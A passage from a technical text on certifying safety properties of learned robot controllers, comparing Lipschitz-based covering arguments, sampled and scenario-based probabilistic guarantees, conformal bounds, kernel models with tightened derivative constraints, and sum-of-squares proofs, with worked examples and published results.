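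This conclusion is false for the rippled curve because the premise is false. The curve's curvature reaches about 79, so the margin would have to be 3.95, more than the whole permitted range of slopes. A finer grid would not certify the curve either, because a fine enough grid would include a distance where the slope is negative. With a correct $L$, the argument never certifies a false property. A loose but correct $L$ only requires more samples. For the plain line $v = 0.5d$, an engineer who could not prove a curvature limit below 79 would need 158 evenly spaced points.

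With more inputs the effort explodes. Twenty cells per axis make 20 cells for one input and $20^6$ = 64 million for six. The margin grows as well, because the corner of a cube is farther from its centre than the middle of a side is. In six dimensions the distance is $\sqrt 6 \approx 2.4$ times as long, and keeping the original radius takes 49 cells per axis, or about 14 billion in total. At 93 microseconds per run, the speed of the quadcopter's flight board, 64 million runs take under two hours and 14 billion take 15 days. (Training can also impose the margins from the start, as in "Kernel models with constraints that hold everywhere".)

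In *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) used the same argument to bound the error of a network that predicts a robot's next state. If the error is at most $e$ at the training points, every other state lies within $b$ of one of them, and the error has Lipschitz constant $L$, then the error is at most $Lb + e$ everywhere. In their one-dimensional illustration, $L$ = 0.192, $b$ = 0.363 and $e$ = 0.116, so the error is at most 0.186. They used such bounds to plan motions for a quadrotor and a seven-joint arm that stay far enough from obstacles to allow for the model's error. But $L$ depends on the true dynamics, which have no known formula, so they estimated it from samples.

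### Estimating a Lipschitz constant

Estimating $L$ from the same samples that check the property can make a false bound appear proven. In the speed example, all 21 measured slopes equal 0.5, so the slope appears constant. The estimated curvature limit and the margin are then both zero, and the tester "proves" two false bounds.

Estimates of $L$ from samples are usually too low, because the steepness between two samples, $|g(x)-g(y)|/\|x-y\|$, never exceeds $L$, and even the largest observed value is often smaller. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) makes this point and calls the common formulas for correcting the estimate upwards "provably unreliable". The same problem arises with noisy samples. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, considered noisy simulations that cover only some of the possible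 inputs. These allow a lower confidence bound on $L$ but no upper one, because $L$ is a supremum over all inputs, including unsampled ones.

Keslin also proves that the lower bound converges to the true constant as the number of sampled inputs grows. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) has a similar result, that the estimate becomes large enough after finitely many random evaluations. This is useful for an optimiser that keeps running, but less so for someone who must sign a certificate after a given number of tests, because the number required depends on the unknown function. The paper adds that the task gets harder as the number of input variables grows.

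*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEVER, an estimator for image classifiers that extrapolates beyond the steepest slope observed.

1. Draw a batch of random points around an image, compute the size of the network's gradient at each, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this for many batches to obtain a collection of maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima, whose cumulative distribution function is

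$$F(w) = \exp\!\left(-\Big(\frac{\gamma - w}{\alpha}\Big)^{\beta}\right) \ \text{ for } w < \gamma, \qquad F(w) = 1 \ \text{ for } w \ge \gamma .$$

The parameter $\gamma$ is the largest value the distribution allows, so the fitted $\gamma$ estimates $L$. It can lie above every gradient in the samples. The choice of distribution comes from extreme value theory. As batches grow, suitably rescaled maxima can converge to only three families of distributions, and only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper limit.

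Weng and colleagues use $L$ to estimate how far an image can change before the network changes its answer. If the winning class leads by 2 points and $L$ is estimated to be 4, the answer appears guaranteed to stay the same within a distance of 0.5. If the true $L$ is 40, it is guaranteed only within 0.05. Underestimating $L$ therefore makes the network look more robust than it is.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows that a Lipschitz constant estimated from sampled gradients can be far too low to serve as a bound. In its example, a staircase function in front of the network rounds each input to one of 255 levels. The steps are flat, so the gradient is zero at almost every point and random sampling finds only zeros. CLEVER then treats the network as constant, although crossing a step can change the output a great deal. A true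 staircase has no Lipschitz constant and so falls outside the method's stated scope, but replacing each jump with a short, steep ramp brings it within scope. If the ramps take up a millionth of the input range, their slope is a million times the average, and 100,000 random gradients will all be zero about 90% of the time.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the method samples many points around each image, so it is likely to escape a region where the gradient is misleading. The method also uses the network's raw scores, before the final squashing function that can flatten gradients. This is a fair defence of using the estimator to compare ordinary networks. But the staircase example concerns whether the estimate can replace $L$ in a proof, and it can't, because the method is only likely to escape such a region, not guaranteed to.

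Knuth and colleagues did more to guard against a low estimate. They applied the same kind of fit to slopes between pairs of samples, rejected it if it failed a goodness-of-fit test, and then replaced $\gamma$ with the upper end of its confidence interval. Their method needs three Lipschitz constants. If each estimate is high enough with probability $\rho$, they put the probability of safety at $\rho^3$ or more, which is 97% for $\rho$ = 0.99. They note that $\rho$ is valid only in the limit of infinitely large batches. In a batch of any fixed size, a staircase function can look flat. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) still recommends the same estimation procedure for robots that learn by trial and error.

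Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, show what is needed to attach a probability to such an estimate. Their program tunes a controller on the real machine and must never try a setting whose performance falls below a safety threshold. To rule out unsafe settings, it needs an upper limit on a norm that measures how sharply performance can vary with the settings. If the limit is too low, the program can run an unsafe experiment, as it does in their toy example. They therefore generate random functions that agree with the measurements so far and set the limit to a high value among the norms of those functions. By their theorem, 64 random functions are enough for a limit that holds with probability 90%, at a confidence of 99%. The theorem assumes that the norm of the true function is an independent draw from the same distribution as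 the norms of the random ones. This is a strong assumption, because the true function is determined by the real machine, not by the process that generates the random functions.

The covering argument needs only an upper limit on the slope, and for the controller on its own, anyone can derive one from its weights. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, reports that computing the smallest such limit, the exact Lipschitz constant, is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for every network. "Convex relaxations that bound a network's derivatives" explains how to get a reasonably tight limit.

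In *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) doubt that useful Lipschitz constants can be obtained for unknown dynamics, and they propose a margin that does not need one. If their learned safety function violates its required inequalities by at most $\varepsilon$ anywhere in its safe set, then tightening the limits on the robot's state by $2\varepsilon/(1-\beta)$ and relaxing the safety condition accordingly keeps the robot safe. Here $\beta$ is a design parameter below 1; with $\beta = 0.9$, the tightening is $20\varepsilon$. Someone must still establish $\varepsilon$ for the whole set.

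### 13,800 passes and no failure

Random testing can do without $L$ if a weaker conclusion is acceptable. Let the tester draw states from some probability distribution, and let $p$ be the probability that a drawn state violates the property. If the draws are independent, the chance that $N$ states all pass is $(1-p)^N$. So if $p$ were greater than $\varepsilon$, a clean run would have a probability below

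$$(1-\varepsilon)^N .$$

For $\varepsilon$ = 0.001, this probability falls to one in a million at $N = \ln(10^6)/(-\ln 0.999) \approx$ 13,800. After that many passes without a failure, a tester can state with 99.9999% confidence that at most 0.1% of the probability mass violates the property. The formula does not depend on the number of inputs or the smoothness of the controller. On the rippled curve, 21 random distances would all have passed only about once in 70 million attempts.

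The calculation rests on three premises, and robots put pressure on each of them.

Sample-based guarantees often assume that the samples are independent, but states from a single flight are not. A ten-minute quadcopter flight gives 390,000 states, each of which depends on the one before it. If the quadcopter never banked steeply in the first second, it probably didn't in the next either. One remedy is to start many separate runs from random states and count each run as a single sample.

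*The controller is fixed before the samples are drawn.* If an engineer finds a failure, retrains the controller and repeats the test on the same states, a pass is weaker evidence, because the retraining depended on the results at those states.

*The robot meets the same distribution in use.* If the thousand trials that the four-legged robot survived in the opening section were independent draws, they support a failure rate below 0.46% at 99% confidence. That bound does not cover the learned attacker, which chose its pushes from a different distribution. If the shift is milder, so that the robot in use visits every set of states at most ten times as often as the tester did, a failure rate of 0.1% in testing becomes at most 1% in use. No such factor exists for states that the tester could never have drawn.

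Even when all three premises hold, a violation rate of 0.1% can mean many violations. If one in a thousand of the quadcopter's states violated a slope bound, a ten-minute flight would contain about 390 violating states. The violations could also be concentrated in one region. Under uniform sampling of a six-dimensional unit cube, they could fill a smaller cube with sides of 0.32, since $0.32^6 \approx 0.001$. With 15 inputs, the sides could be 0.63, so the controller could violate the bound throughout a block that spans nearly two thirds of the range of every input.

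### When the samples have shaped the controller

Test states can still be used for certification if the controller was trained on them, but more of them are needed. In the simplest case, an engineer tests 1,000 finished controllers on the same states and keeps one that passes. The probability that any bad controller passes is at most $1000\,(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Reducing this bound to one in a million takes about 20,700 samples, compared with 13,800 for a single controller.

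Training chooses among infinitely many controllers, so counting them no longer works. The *scenario approach* from control theory counts fitted parameters instead. It applies to convex optimisation problems in which a constraint should hold at every state but the program imposes it only at $N$ random ones. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, give the rule in this form:

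$$N \ \ge\ \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + d\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of fitted parameters and $\delta$ is now the permitted probability that the result is wrong. The parameter count matters because at most $d$ of the samples determine the solution of such a problem, while the others behave much like fresh tests. With 17 fitted parameters and the same targets as before, $\varepsilon$ = 0.001 and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the rule asks for about 62,000 samples. Its main limitation is convexity, since a neural network's constraints are not convex in all of its weights together.

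*Conformal methods* avoid the parameter count by keeping some samples out of training. Take $n$ held-out states and compute the trained controller's slope at each. If the next state comes from the same distribution, it is no more likely than any other to have the largest slope, so the chance that its slope exceeds all $n$ held-out slopes is at most $1/(n+1)$. With 999 held-out states, the chance that every held-out slope is below 1.5 and the next one is above it is therefore at most 0.1%, whatever the size of the network.

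With 999 held-out states, the 0.1% is an average over all the held-out sets that the engineer might have drawn. For as many as 37% of those sets ($0.999^{999} \approx 0.37$), more than 0.1% of states have a slope above the largest one in the set. To be 99.9999% confident that the set drawn is not one of these, the engineer again needs about 13,800 held-out states.

### From a small volume to a statement about every point

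*Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (Boffi, Tu and colleagues, 2020) gave an early bound on the size of the regions where a learned certificate fails. The method learns a Lyapunov function $V$ for a robot whose dynamics can be observed but not written down. It takes $n$ trajectories from independent random starting points and searches for a $V$ that decreases along all of them with a small margin. Each trajectory counts as one sample, so the samples are independent, as the bound requires.

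Boffi and colleagues prove that the probability of $V$ failing somewhere along a new trajectory shrinks roughly like $k/n$, up to logarithmic factors, where $k$ is the effective number of parameters in $V$ and $n$ is the number of samples. The scenario approach gives the same scaling, but this result also covers smooth neural networks. Its constants are less sharp. They depend on the margin and on limits for the derivatives of $V$, and the proof leaves one constant unspecified.

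The next step turns probability into geometry. If the violating set has a volume of at most $\varepsilon$, it cannot contain a ball with a larger volume than that. So every point that is not too close to the edge of the region has a non-violating point within the distance

$$r(\varepsilon) = \left(\frac{\varepsilon\,\mathrm{vol}(X)}{\mathrm{vol}(B_1)}\right)^{1/p},$$

where $p$ is now the number of state variables and $B_1$ is the ball of radius 1. A limit on derivatives then carries the inequality from the good point to its neighbour, at the price of a margin. This is the covering argument again, with random tests in place of chosen centres.

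In this form, the number of dimensions matters again. In the six-dimensional unit cube, a violating volume of 0.1% gives $r$ = 0.24, about a quarter of the cube's width. In the grid of 64 million cells, no point is more than 0.061 from the nearest cell centre. A tester needs about 51 million random samples to reduce $r$ to that distance for a fixed controller at the confidence used above. That is nearly as many samples as the grid has cells, so random testing seemed to need far fewer samples in high dimensions because it was establishing a weaker guarantee.

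For the Lyapunov function, Boffi and colleagues also assume that trajectories from neighbouring starting points stay close together. Their theorem then shows that $V$ decreases everywhere on a slightly smaller set except in a ball around the goal. Shrinking the ball to a radius $\zeta$ takes on the order of $k\,\zeta^{-2p}$ trajectories. With six state variables ($p = 6$), halving the radius multiplies the number of trajectories by $2^{12} = 4{,}096$. Boffi and colleagues describe this exponential growth in $p$ as unavoidable without further assumptions about the system.

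Boffi and colleagues measured error in their experiments as the share of trajectories on which the certificate's inequality fails at some step. They did not convert it into a statement about every point. In one experiment, a hand-tuned controller restores the stance of a simulated Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, after a random shove. They trained a Lyapunov function on 50,000 trajectories and tested it on 10,000 new ones. The upper limit on its error, at 99% confidence, was 1.11% in the median of 30 trials. When they instead held back a tenth of the 50,000 trajectories for checking, the limit was 1.99%. The robot can still recover on a trajectory where the inequality fails, so these figures are not rates of falling. In a second experiment, they learned a contraction metric, the measure of distance in a contraction proof, for a six-dimensional mathematical test system. With 4,000 samples,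 the corresponding limits were 5.85% and 8.02%.

### Proof and sampling on the same systems

Kong and colleagues try a proof and a sampling method on the same problems. Their robots are subject to continuous random disturbances, and the task is to reach a goal without first entering an unsafe set. The certificate is a function $V$ that is non-negative everywhere, at most 1 at the starting states and at least $\beta$ on the unsafe set. Outside the goal and the unsafe set, it must satisfy

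$$\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,\pi(x)) + \frac12 \sum_{i,j} S_{ij}(x)\,\frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}(x) \ <\ 0,$$

where $S$ describes the strength of the disturbances. The left side is the average rate at which $V$ changes. If it is negative, $V$ tends to fall and seldom climbs from 1 to $\beta$, so the robot reaches its goal safely with a probability of at least $1 - 1/\beta$. With $\beta$ = 20, this is 95%. A neural network serves as $V$, and the inequality is a constraint on its first and second derivatives over a whole region.

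The *bound-based method* divides the region into cells. For each cell, the program computes limits that are valid at every point inside it, and training reduces the sum of the worst possible violations. During training, the program splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that meet the conditions by a wide margin. A sum of zero proves the certificate.

The *scenario-based method* uses random states instead of cells. It trains the network in the ordinary way, then freezes every layer except the last. Since $V$ and its derivatives depend linearly on the last layer's weights, fitting those weights to the sampled constraints is a linear program, which is convex and quick to solve. The sample count above then applies. Without this final fitting step, every pre-trained network violated at least one sampled constraint.

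The verification benchmarks use an inverted pendulum and an artificial linear system whose number of state variables is easy to increase. For the scenario-based method, the table gives the runs with a million samples, which have a confidence of $1 - 10^{-9}$.

| System | Bound-based: time | Cells | Scenario-based: time | Violating mass at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 states | 7 min | 9,227 | 30 s | 0.0056% |
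| Linear, 2 states | 14 s | 607 | 92 s | 0.013% |
| Linear, 3 states | 11 min | 7,319 | 93 s | 0.013% |
| Linear, 4 states | 71 min | 61,228 | 31 s | 0.0056% |
| Linear, 5 states | 32 h | 342,208 | 31 s | 0.0056% |
| Linear, 10 states | skipped | – | 94 s | 0.013% |

The bound-based method stops being practical at about five state variables, which is still an improvement on an earlier train-then-verify method, which ran out of memory at three. The scenario-based method's running time depends on the size of the last layer, not the number of states. Its faster runs have 16 neurons feeding that layer, and its slower runs have 64.

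The bound-based method can also train the controller and the certificate together. Kong and colleagues did this for a simplified model of the XV-15, a NASA tilt-rotor aircraft. The model has three state variables, and the computer needed about 23 hours and 167,411 cells to prove that the aircraft has at least a 95% probability of passing safely from near-hover to forward flight.

The scenario-based results have much higher success probabilities, 99.7% or more, but these follow only if the certificate's constraints hold throughout the region. The theorem guarantees the constraints only outside a small exceptional set, and nobody has checked them inside it. With ten states, that set could be a cube with sides of about 85 in a region 200 wide.

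How the program draws its samples also matters. In the ten-state problem, the starting states fill about one part in $10^{13}$ of the region's volume, so a million uniform samples would almost certainly miss them. Kong and colleagues therefore draw 10% of their samples from the starting states, 10% each from the goal and the unsafe set, and the rest from elsewhere. The theorem allows any distribution, but the violating mass is then measured under that distribution rather than by volume.

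### Is a small exceptional set good enough?

There is a good case for settling for a sampled guarantee. Random tests need no formula for the dynamics, and on real hardware they include the friction, delays and sensor errors that a mathematical model may leave out. If the samples come from actual operation, they also weight each state by how often the robot visits it. A proof over a box has no such weighting, so a verifier may reject a good controller because of a violation in a corner that the robot never reaches. Samples also take little compute in simulation. A billion samples without a violation would bound the violating mass below $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$ at the confidence used above, which is on average less than one bad command in 180 ten-minute flights. Kong and colleagues recommend their scenario-based method on similar grounds, as a principled option for systems with too many states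 for a proof.

A guarantee from a finite number of samples may well be enough for a requirement such as a comfort limit on jerk, where each violation does a little harm. It is not enough when another proof relies on the bound, because that proof may need the bound to hold at the states that violate it.

A slope violation that random samples will probably miss can still make the balancing robot with $\dot x = x + u$ settle in the wrong place. Its contraction proof needed $u' \le -1.5$ everywhere. Suppose the lean $x$ ranges from −1 to 1 and the controller is $u = -1.5x$, except that the command jumps up by 0.35 on a steep ramp between $x$ = 0.5 and $x$ = 0.50002. The slope bound then fails on 0.001% of the range, and 13,800 random slope checks have about an 87% chance of all missing it. The robot still returns to upright if it starts to the left of the ramp, but to the right $\dot x = 0.35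 - 0.5x$, so it settles at a lean of 0.7. About a quarter of all starting positions lead to this wrong resting point.

A tester who also compared the commands themselves would catch this violation, because the command should fall by at least 0.3 between leans of 0.4 and 0.6, but it rises by 0.05.

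## Kernel models with constraints that hold everywhere

The covering argument requires a proven limit on how fast the slope can change. For kernel models, that limit follows from the model's weights. Training can therefore impose the margins while fitting the data, so that the trained function satisfies the required derivative or shape bound at every point of the region.

### A learned function with a known norm

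A kernel $k(x,y)$ measures how similar two inputs are. The most common one is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 when the inputs coincide and is close to zero when they are several widths $\sigma$ apart. Kernel regression adds up copies of the kernel, one at each data point:

$$f(x) = \sum_{n=1}^N a_n\,k(x, x_n).$$

To learn a controller this way, an engineer could record states $x_n$ together with an expert's commands $y_n$ and let a program choose the weights $a_n$ that minimise

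$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N \big(y_n - f(x_n)\big)^2 + \lambda\|f\|^2, \qquad \|f\|^2 = \sum_{i,j} a_i a_j\,k(x_i,x_j).$$

The first term rewards a good fit. The second penalises the *norm* of $f$, and a function with a small norm changes gently. Tokmak and colleagues, in the previous section, had to estimate such a norm because their function described an unknown machine. Here the program outputs $f$, so the norm of $f$ is known.

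Sums of this form, together with their limits, make up a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*. It has an inner product $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ with a useful property: the value of $f$ at a point is the inner product of $f$ with the copy of the kernel at that point. If the kernel is smooth enough, the same works for derivatives. For any weighted sum $D$ of partial derivatives,

$$f(x) = \langle f,\ k(x,\cdot)\rangle, \qquad Df(x) = \langle f,\ D_x k(x,\cdot)\rangle .$$

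Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó prove this for functions with several outputs too, which a controller for four motors would need.

### From infinitely many constraints to 21

The aim is to satisfy the common form of a derivative constraint, $0 \le b + Df(x)$, at every $x$ in a region $K$. Choose centres $x_1, \dots, x_M$ whose balls of radius $\delta$ cover $K$. For any $x$ in the ball around $x_m$, the reproducing property gives

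$$|Df(x) - Df(x_m)| = |\langle f,\ D_xk(x,\cdot) - D_xk(x_m,\cdot)\rangle| \ \le\ \|f\|\cdot\|D_xk(x,\cdot) - D_xk(x_m,\cdot)\| .$$

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz: an inner product never exceeds the product of the two norms. Let $\eta$ be the largest value that the last factor takes on any of the balls. It depends on the kernel, on $D$ and on the radius, but not on the data or on $f$. Now require

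$$\eta\,\|f\| \ \le\ b + Df(x_m) \qquad \text{for } m = 1, \dots, M .$$

Then at every point of $K$,

$$b + Df(x) \ \ge\ b + Df(x_m) - \eta\|f\| \ \ge\ 0 .$$

This is the tightening that Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó introduced in 2020. It is the covering argument again, with $\eta\|f\|$ as the margin.

For a Gaussian kernel of width 1 and the first derivative, the definition of $\eta$ works out to

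$$\eta = \sqrt{2\left(1 - (1-\delta^2)\,e^{-\delta^2/2}\right)} .$$

In the speed example, using the 21 test distances as centres with radius 0.05 m gives $\eta \approx 0.087$. If the learned speed curve has a norm of 3 and must never fall as the distance grows, its slope must be at least 0.26 at each centre.

The rippled curve passed all 21 plain checks with a slope of 0.5 at the centres, but a function in this family that bent as sharply and had the same slope there would fail the checks used here. For this kernel, applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the second derivative gives $|f''(x)| \le \sqrt3\,\|f\|$. Any function in the family that bends as sharply as the ripple therefore has a norm of at least 45, and it would need a slope of at least 3.9 at every centre to pass.

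The tightening can also reject a good function. Take

$$f(d) = 3\,e^{-(d-3)^2/2},$$

a single copy of the kernel with weight 3, so its norm is 3. It rises all the way from 0 to 2 m, but its slope at $d=0$ is only 0.10. It fails the tightened constraint at four of the 21 centres, those from 0 to 0.3 m. With a radius of 1 cm, the required slope drops to 0.05, and the function passes at all 101 centres.

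A two-sided bound needs a margin on each side. For $0 \le v' \le 1.5$, the slope at every centre must lie between $\eta\|f\|$ and $1.5 - \eta\|f\|$, which is possible only if the norm is at most 8.7. For small radii, $\eta$ grows with the inverse square of the kernel width, so a kernel of width 20 cm needs a margin about 25 times as large for the same norm. With a radius above roughly 0.63 widths, $\eta$ is larger than $1/\sigma$. Because the slope of a function can never exceed $\|f\|/\sigma$, the only function that then satisfies a monotonicity constraint is $f=0$.

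Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó proved a second version in 2022 for constraints on whole matrices, such as convexity in several inputs. At each centre $x_m$, every eigenvalue of $\mathrm{diag}(b) + Df(x_m)$ must be at least $\eta\|f\|$. The proof applies the same argument to $u^\top Df(x)\,u$ for every unit vector $u$.

### Solving the tightened problem

The tightened problem has finitely many constraints, but it still asks for a function, which could have infinitely many degrees of freedom. The *representer theorem* removes this difficulty. For a single constraint it shows that the best function has the form

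$$f(x) = \sum_{n=1}^N a_n\,k(x,x_n) + \sum_{m=1}^M c_m\,D_{x_m}k(x_m,x) .$$

This holds because any candidate splits into a part of this form and a remainder orthogonal to all these building blocks. By the reproducing property, the remainder contributes nothing to the values at the data points or to $Df$ at the centres. It only adds to the norm, which raises the penalty and widens the required margin, so dropping it never makes the candidate worse. With 40 demonstrations and 21 centres, the program has 61 unknowns.

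In terms of those numbers, $\|f\|$ is the length of a vector and $Df(x_m)$ is a linear function. A constraint that a length not exceed a linear function is a *second-order cone* constraint, which is convex and which standard solvers can handle. Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó say that the worst-case work per iteration scales with the cube of the number of unknowns, and suggest using data points as centres where possible to reduce that number.

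How much worse is the tightened solution than the best function that truly satisfies the constraint everywhere? Nobody can compute that best function directly, but two solvable problems bracket it. Dropping the margins leaves a discretised problem, which is too permissive. If $v_{\text{disc}}$, $\bar v$ and $v_\eta$ are the smallest objective values for the discretised, the true and the tightened problem, then

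$$v_{\text{disc}} \le \bar v \le v_\eta .$$

For the regression objective above, this also limits the distance between the functions:

$$\|f_\eta - \bar f\| \le \sqrt{(v_\eta - v_{\text{disc}})/\lambda} .$$

Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$ and the two computed values differ by 0.001. The distance between the two functions is then at most 0.1. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, their commands differ by at most 0.1 everywhere, and so do their slopes.

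If the gap is too large, a finer cover will reduce it, but refining everywhere is wasteful. The *soap bubble algorithm* from the 2022 paper refines only where the constraints bind:

1. Cover the region with a few large balls and solve the tightened problem.
2. Find the balls whose constraint holds with equality. These are the ones that hold the solution back, and they "burst".
3. Cover the area of each burst ball with smaller balls, keep all the others, and solve again.

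Every round solves a properly tightened problem, so the user can stop after any round with a function that satisfies the constraint everywhere. For a single scalar constraint, Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó prove that the rounds converge to the solution of the original problem if that solution is unique. They tested the algorithm by fitting a curve that had to pass through three points and stay above 0.5 on the interval from 0.2 to 0.8. Starting from 30 balls, it needed fewer balls and less time than a uniform cover to reach the same accuracy.

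Enforcing a constraint everywhere did not clearly reduce accuracy in the 2020 paper's comparison on nine standard data sets. The task was to learn several quantile curves that must not cross, and the rival method only penalised crossings. The tightened method had lower error on four data sets and higher error on five, and no difference was larger than the spread between runs.

### A path through a cavern

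The clearest demonstration in the 2022 paper is a simulated underwater vehicle that has to pass through a cavern without touching the floor or the ceiling. It moves forward at constant speed, and its depth $z$ obeys $\ddot z = -\dot z + u$, where $u$ is the thrust. The task is to minimise the total squared thrust while

$$z_{\text{low}}(t) \le z(t) \le z_{\text{up}}(t) \quad \text{at every time } t .$$

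Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó derive a kernel from the vehicle's equation of motion. Its function space contains exactly the motions that the vehicle can perform from its starting state, and the squared norm of a motion is the squared thrust it needs. The program searches for the motion with the smallest norm that stays between the walls. The walls are step functions, constant on each short time interval.

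If the constraints apply only at the centres of those intervals, the planned path satisfies all of them but still hits the wall in several places. Adding the margin $\eta\|f\|$ keeps the path clear of the wall at all times. This is proved for the whole time range, because the intervals cover all of it and the margin is a true bound.

However, the experiment plans one trajectory and does not learn a feedback controller. The input region is a time interval rather than a set of states, so one dimension is enough. The constraint also bounds the vehicle's position, not a derivative. If a current pushed the real vehicle off its path, the proof would not cover its actual position.

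### A robot arm and 729 centres

Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó's second robotics experiment does constrain slopes. It uses an arm with two or three segments that moves in a plane. The inputs are the segment lengths and joint angles, four or six numbers scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The outputs are the two coordinates of the arm's tip and the sine of its orientation. The program learns this relation from 40 noisy measurements. The result models the arm's geometry, so it is again not a controller, although a controller could use it.

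The measurements alone are too few, so the program also receives some knowledge about slopes. If a segment points to the right, lengthening it moves the tip to the right; if it points to the left, the tip moves left. For each segment $i$ and each coordinate $l$ of the tip, the constraint is

$$c_{il}(x)\,\frac{\partial f_l}{\partial L_i}(x) \ \ge\ 0,$$

where $L_i$ is the length of the segment and $c_{il}(x)$ is the true slope, a cosine or sine of the joint angles. The learned slope must have the same sign as the true one.

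The table compares the largest runs for each arm. The violation is the average amount by which the slopes break the constraint at 400 test inputs. The error is the mean squared error of the three outputs.

| | No constraint | Constraint at centres | Tightened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4 inputs, 256 centres** | | | |
| Violation | 0.037 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Error | 0.611 | 0.486 | 0.484 |
| Time | under 0.01 s | 2.4 s | 3.1 s |
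| **6 inputs, 729 centres** | | | |
| Violation | 0.040 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Error | 1.636 | 1.511 | 1.345 |
| Time | under 0.01 s | 54.7 s | 70.0 s |

Imposing the constraint, even without margins, accounts for most of the reduction in violation. The margins reduce the remaining violation and take about 28% more computing time in both cases. With six inputs, they also improve the fit noticeably.

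But a measured violation of 0.001 is not zero, and a region guarantee would have made it exactly zero. The theorem is not at fault, because the experiment did not meet its conditions. The balls had a radius of only one hundredth of the grid step. With four inputs, the volume of such a ball is

$$\frac{\pi^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{100}\right)^4 \approx 5\times10^{-8}$$

of a grid cell, or about 5 parts in 100 million. With six inputs it is about 5 parts in a trillion. The constraints were therefore enforced on next to nothing, and everything between the balls was left to the smoothness of the function.

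Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó state that the cover is partial. A full cover could have forced the model towards the useless solution $f=0$, because the required sign of the slope flips whenever a segment swings through the vertical or the horizontal. Where a ball on one side of a flip overlapped a ball on the other, the slope would have to be both non-negative and non-positive, and therefore zero, and there are many such flips. Tiny balls avoid this conflict. For numerical stability, the experiment also leaves out centres where the true slope is smaller than 0.1.

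A second gap is that the formula for $\eta$ contains the minimum of a kernel derivative over a ball, but the experiment used the smallest value among 1,000 random points. A sampled minimum can only be too high, which makes $\eta$ too small. This is the same mistake as estimating a Lipschitz constant from samples, but it is much milder here because the function has a known formula. For a Gaussian kernel, a safe lower bound on the minimum can be derived in one line of algebra.

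The cover is harder to repair. One would have to cut out a band of angles around every flip and cover what remains. Even without the flips, a grid of 729 balls fills the six-dimensional unit cube only if each has a radius of about 0.41. With a kernel of width 1, $\eta$ is then 0.68, and a function of norm 3 would need a slope of 2.05 at every centre, when the steepest slope it can have anywhere is 3. Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó themselves recommend the method for small to moderate numbers of inputs. (Networks with built-in shape constraints avoid covers altogether, as "Neural networks whose structure fixes their shape" explains.)

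A full cover is practical with two inputs. In an economics example from the same paper, 225 rectangles cover the whole region, and the model is monotone in both inputs and jointly convex. The program also estimated $\eta$ from random points in this example, using 50.

### Polynomials that are sums of squares

An older technique proves inequalities without a cover or a margin. If a polynomial is a sum of squares of other polynomials, it cannot be negative anywhere. For example, let the speed of the robot arm near a person be

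$$v(d) = d^2 - \tfrac13 d^3, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad v'(d) = 2d - d^2 .$$

The two slope bounds $0 \le v' \le 1.5$ on the interval from 0 to 2 m follow from two identities:

$$1.5 - v'(d) = (d-1)^2 + 0.5, \qquad v'(d) = 1\cdot d\,(2-d) .$$

The right side of the first equation is positive for every $d$. The right side of the second is 1, which is a square, times $d(2-d)$, which is non-negative exactly on the interval. This completes the proof, even though the slope is zero at both ends. The tightening would rule out this behaviour because it requires a positive slope at the 0 m and 2 m centres.

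In general, a program looks for a symmetric matrix $A$ without negative eigenvalues such that $p(x) = m(x)^\top A\,m(x)$, where $m(x)$ is a list of monomials such as $1, x_1, x_2, x_1x_2$. To prove $p \ge 0$ only on a set described by polynomial inequalities $g_i(x) \ge 0$, it looks for sums of squares $s_0, s_1, \dots$ with

$$p = s_0 + s_1g_1 + s_2g_2 + \dots$$

Finding them is a *semidefinite program*, a convex problem whose unknowns are matrices without negative eigenvalues. Its size grows with the number of monomials. For a polynomial of degree 6, $A$ has 84 rows if there are six inputs and 816 if there are 15. Some non-negative polynomials in several variables are not sums of squares, so the search can fail even when the property is true. Raising the degree of the multipliers often helps, but Groudiev, Schramm and colleagues note in *Sampling-Based Global Optimal Control and Estimation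 via Semidefinite Programming* (2025) that solving the problem often takes too much computation before the degree is high enough.

Devonport, Yin and Arcak (2020) combine kernel models with sums of squares in *Bayesian Safe Learning and Control with Sum-of-Squares Analysis and Polynomial Kernels*. They learn the unknown part $w(x)$ of a robot's dynamics with a Gaussian process, which is kernel regression with an error estimate. Because the kernel is a polynomial, the prediction $m(x)$ and its variance are also polynomials. They then search for a polynomial controller and a polynomial Lyapunov function $V$ such that $V$ decreases for every error in $w$ up to a fixed multiple of the predicted standard deviation. A sum-of-squares identity proves this decrease at every point except the origin in the set where $V$ is below some level.

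For the learned model, this guarantee holds over the whole region and covers the controller and the dynamics together. The guarantee for the true robot is weaker. It holds with a chosen probability, and only if the error stays within the multiple. Devonport and colleagues assume a value for that multiple because the exact one is difficult to compute. When $V$ and the controller are both unknown, the search is also no longer convex, so the program alternates between them, fixing one while it improves the other. The known part of the dynamics must also be polynomial.

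### Kernel sums of squares

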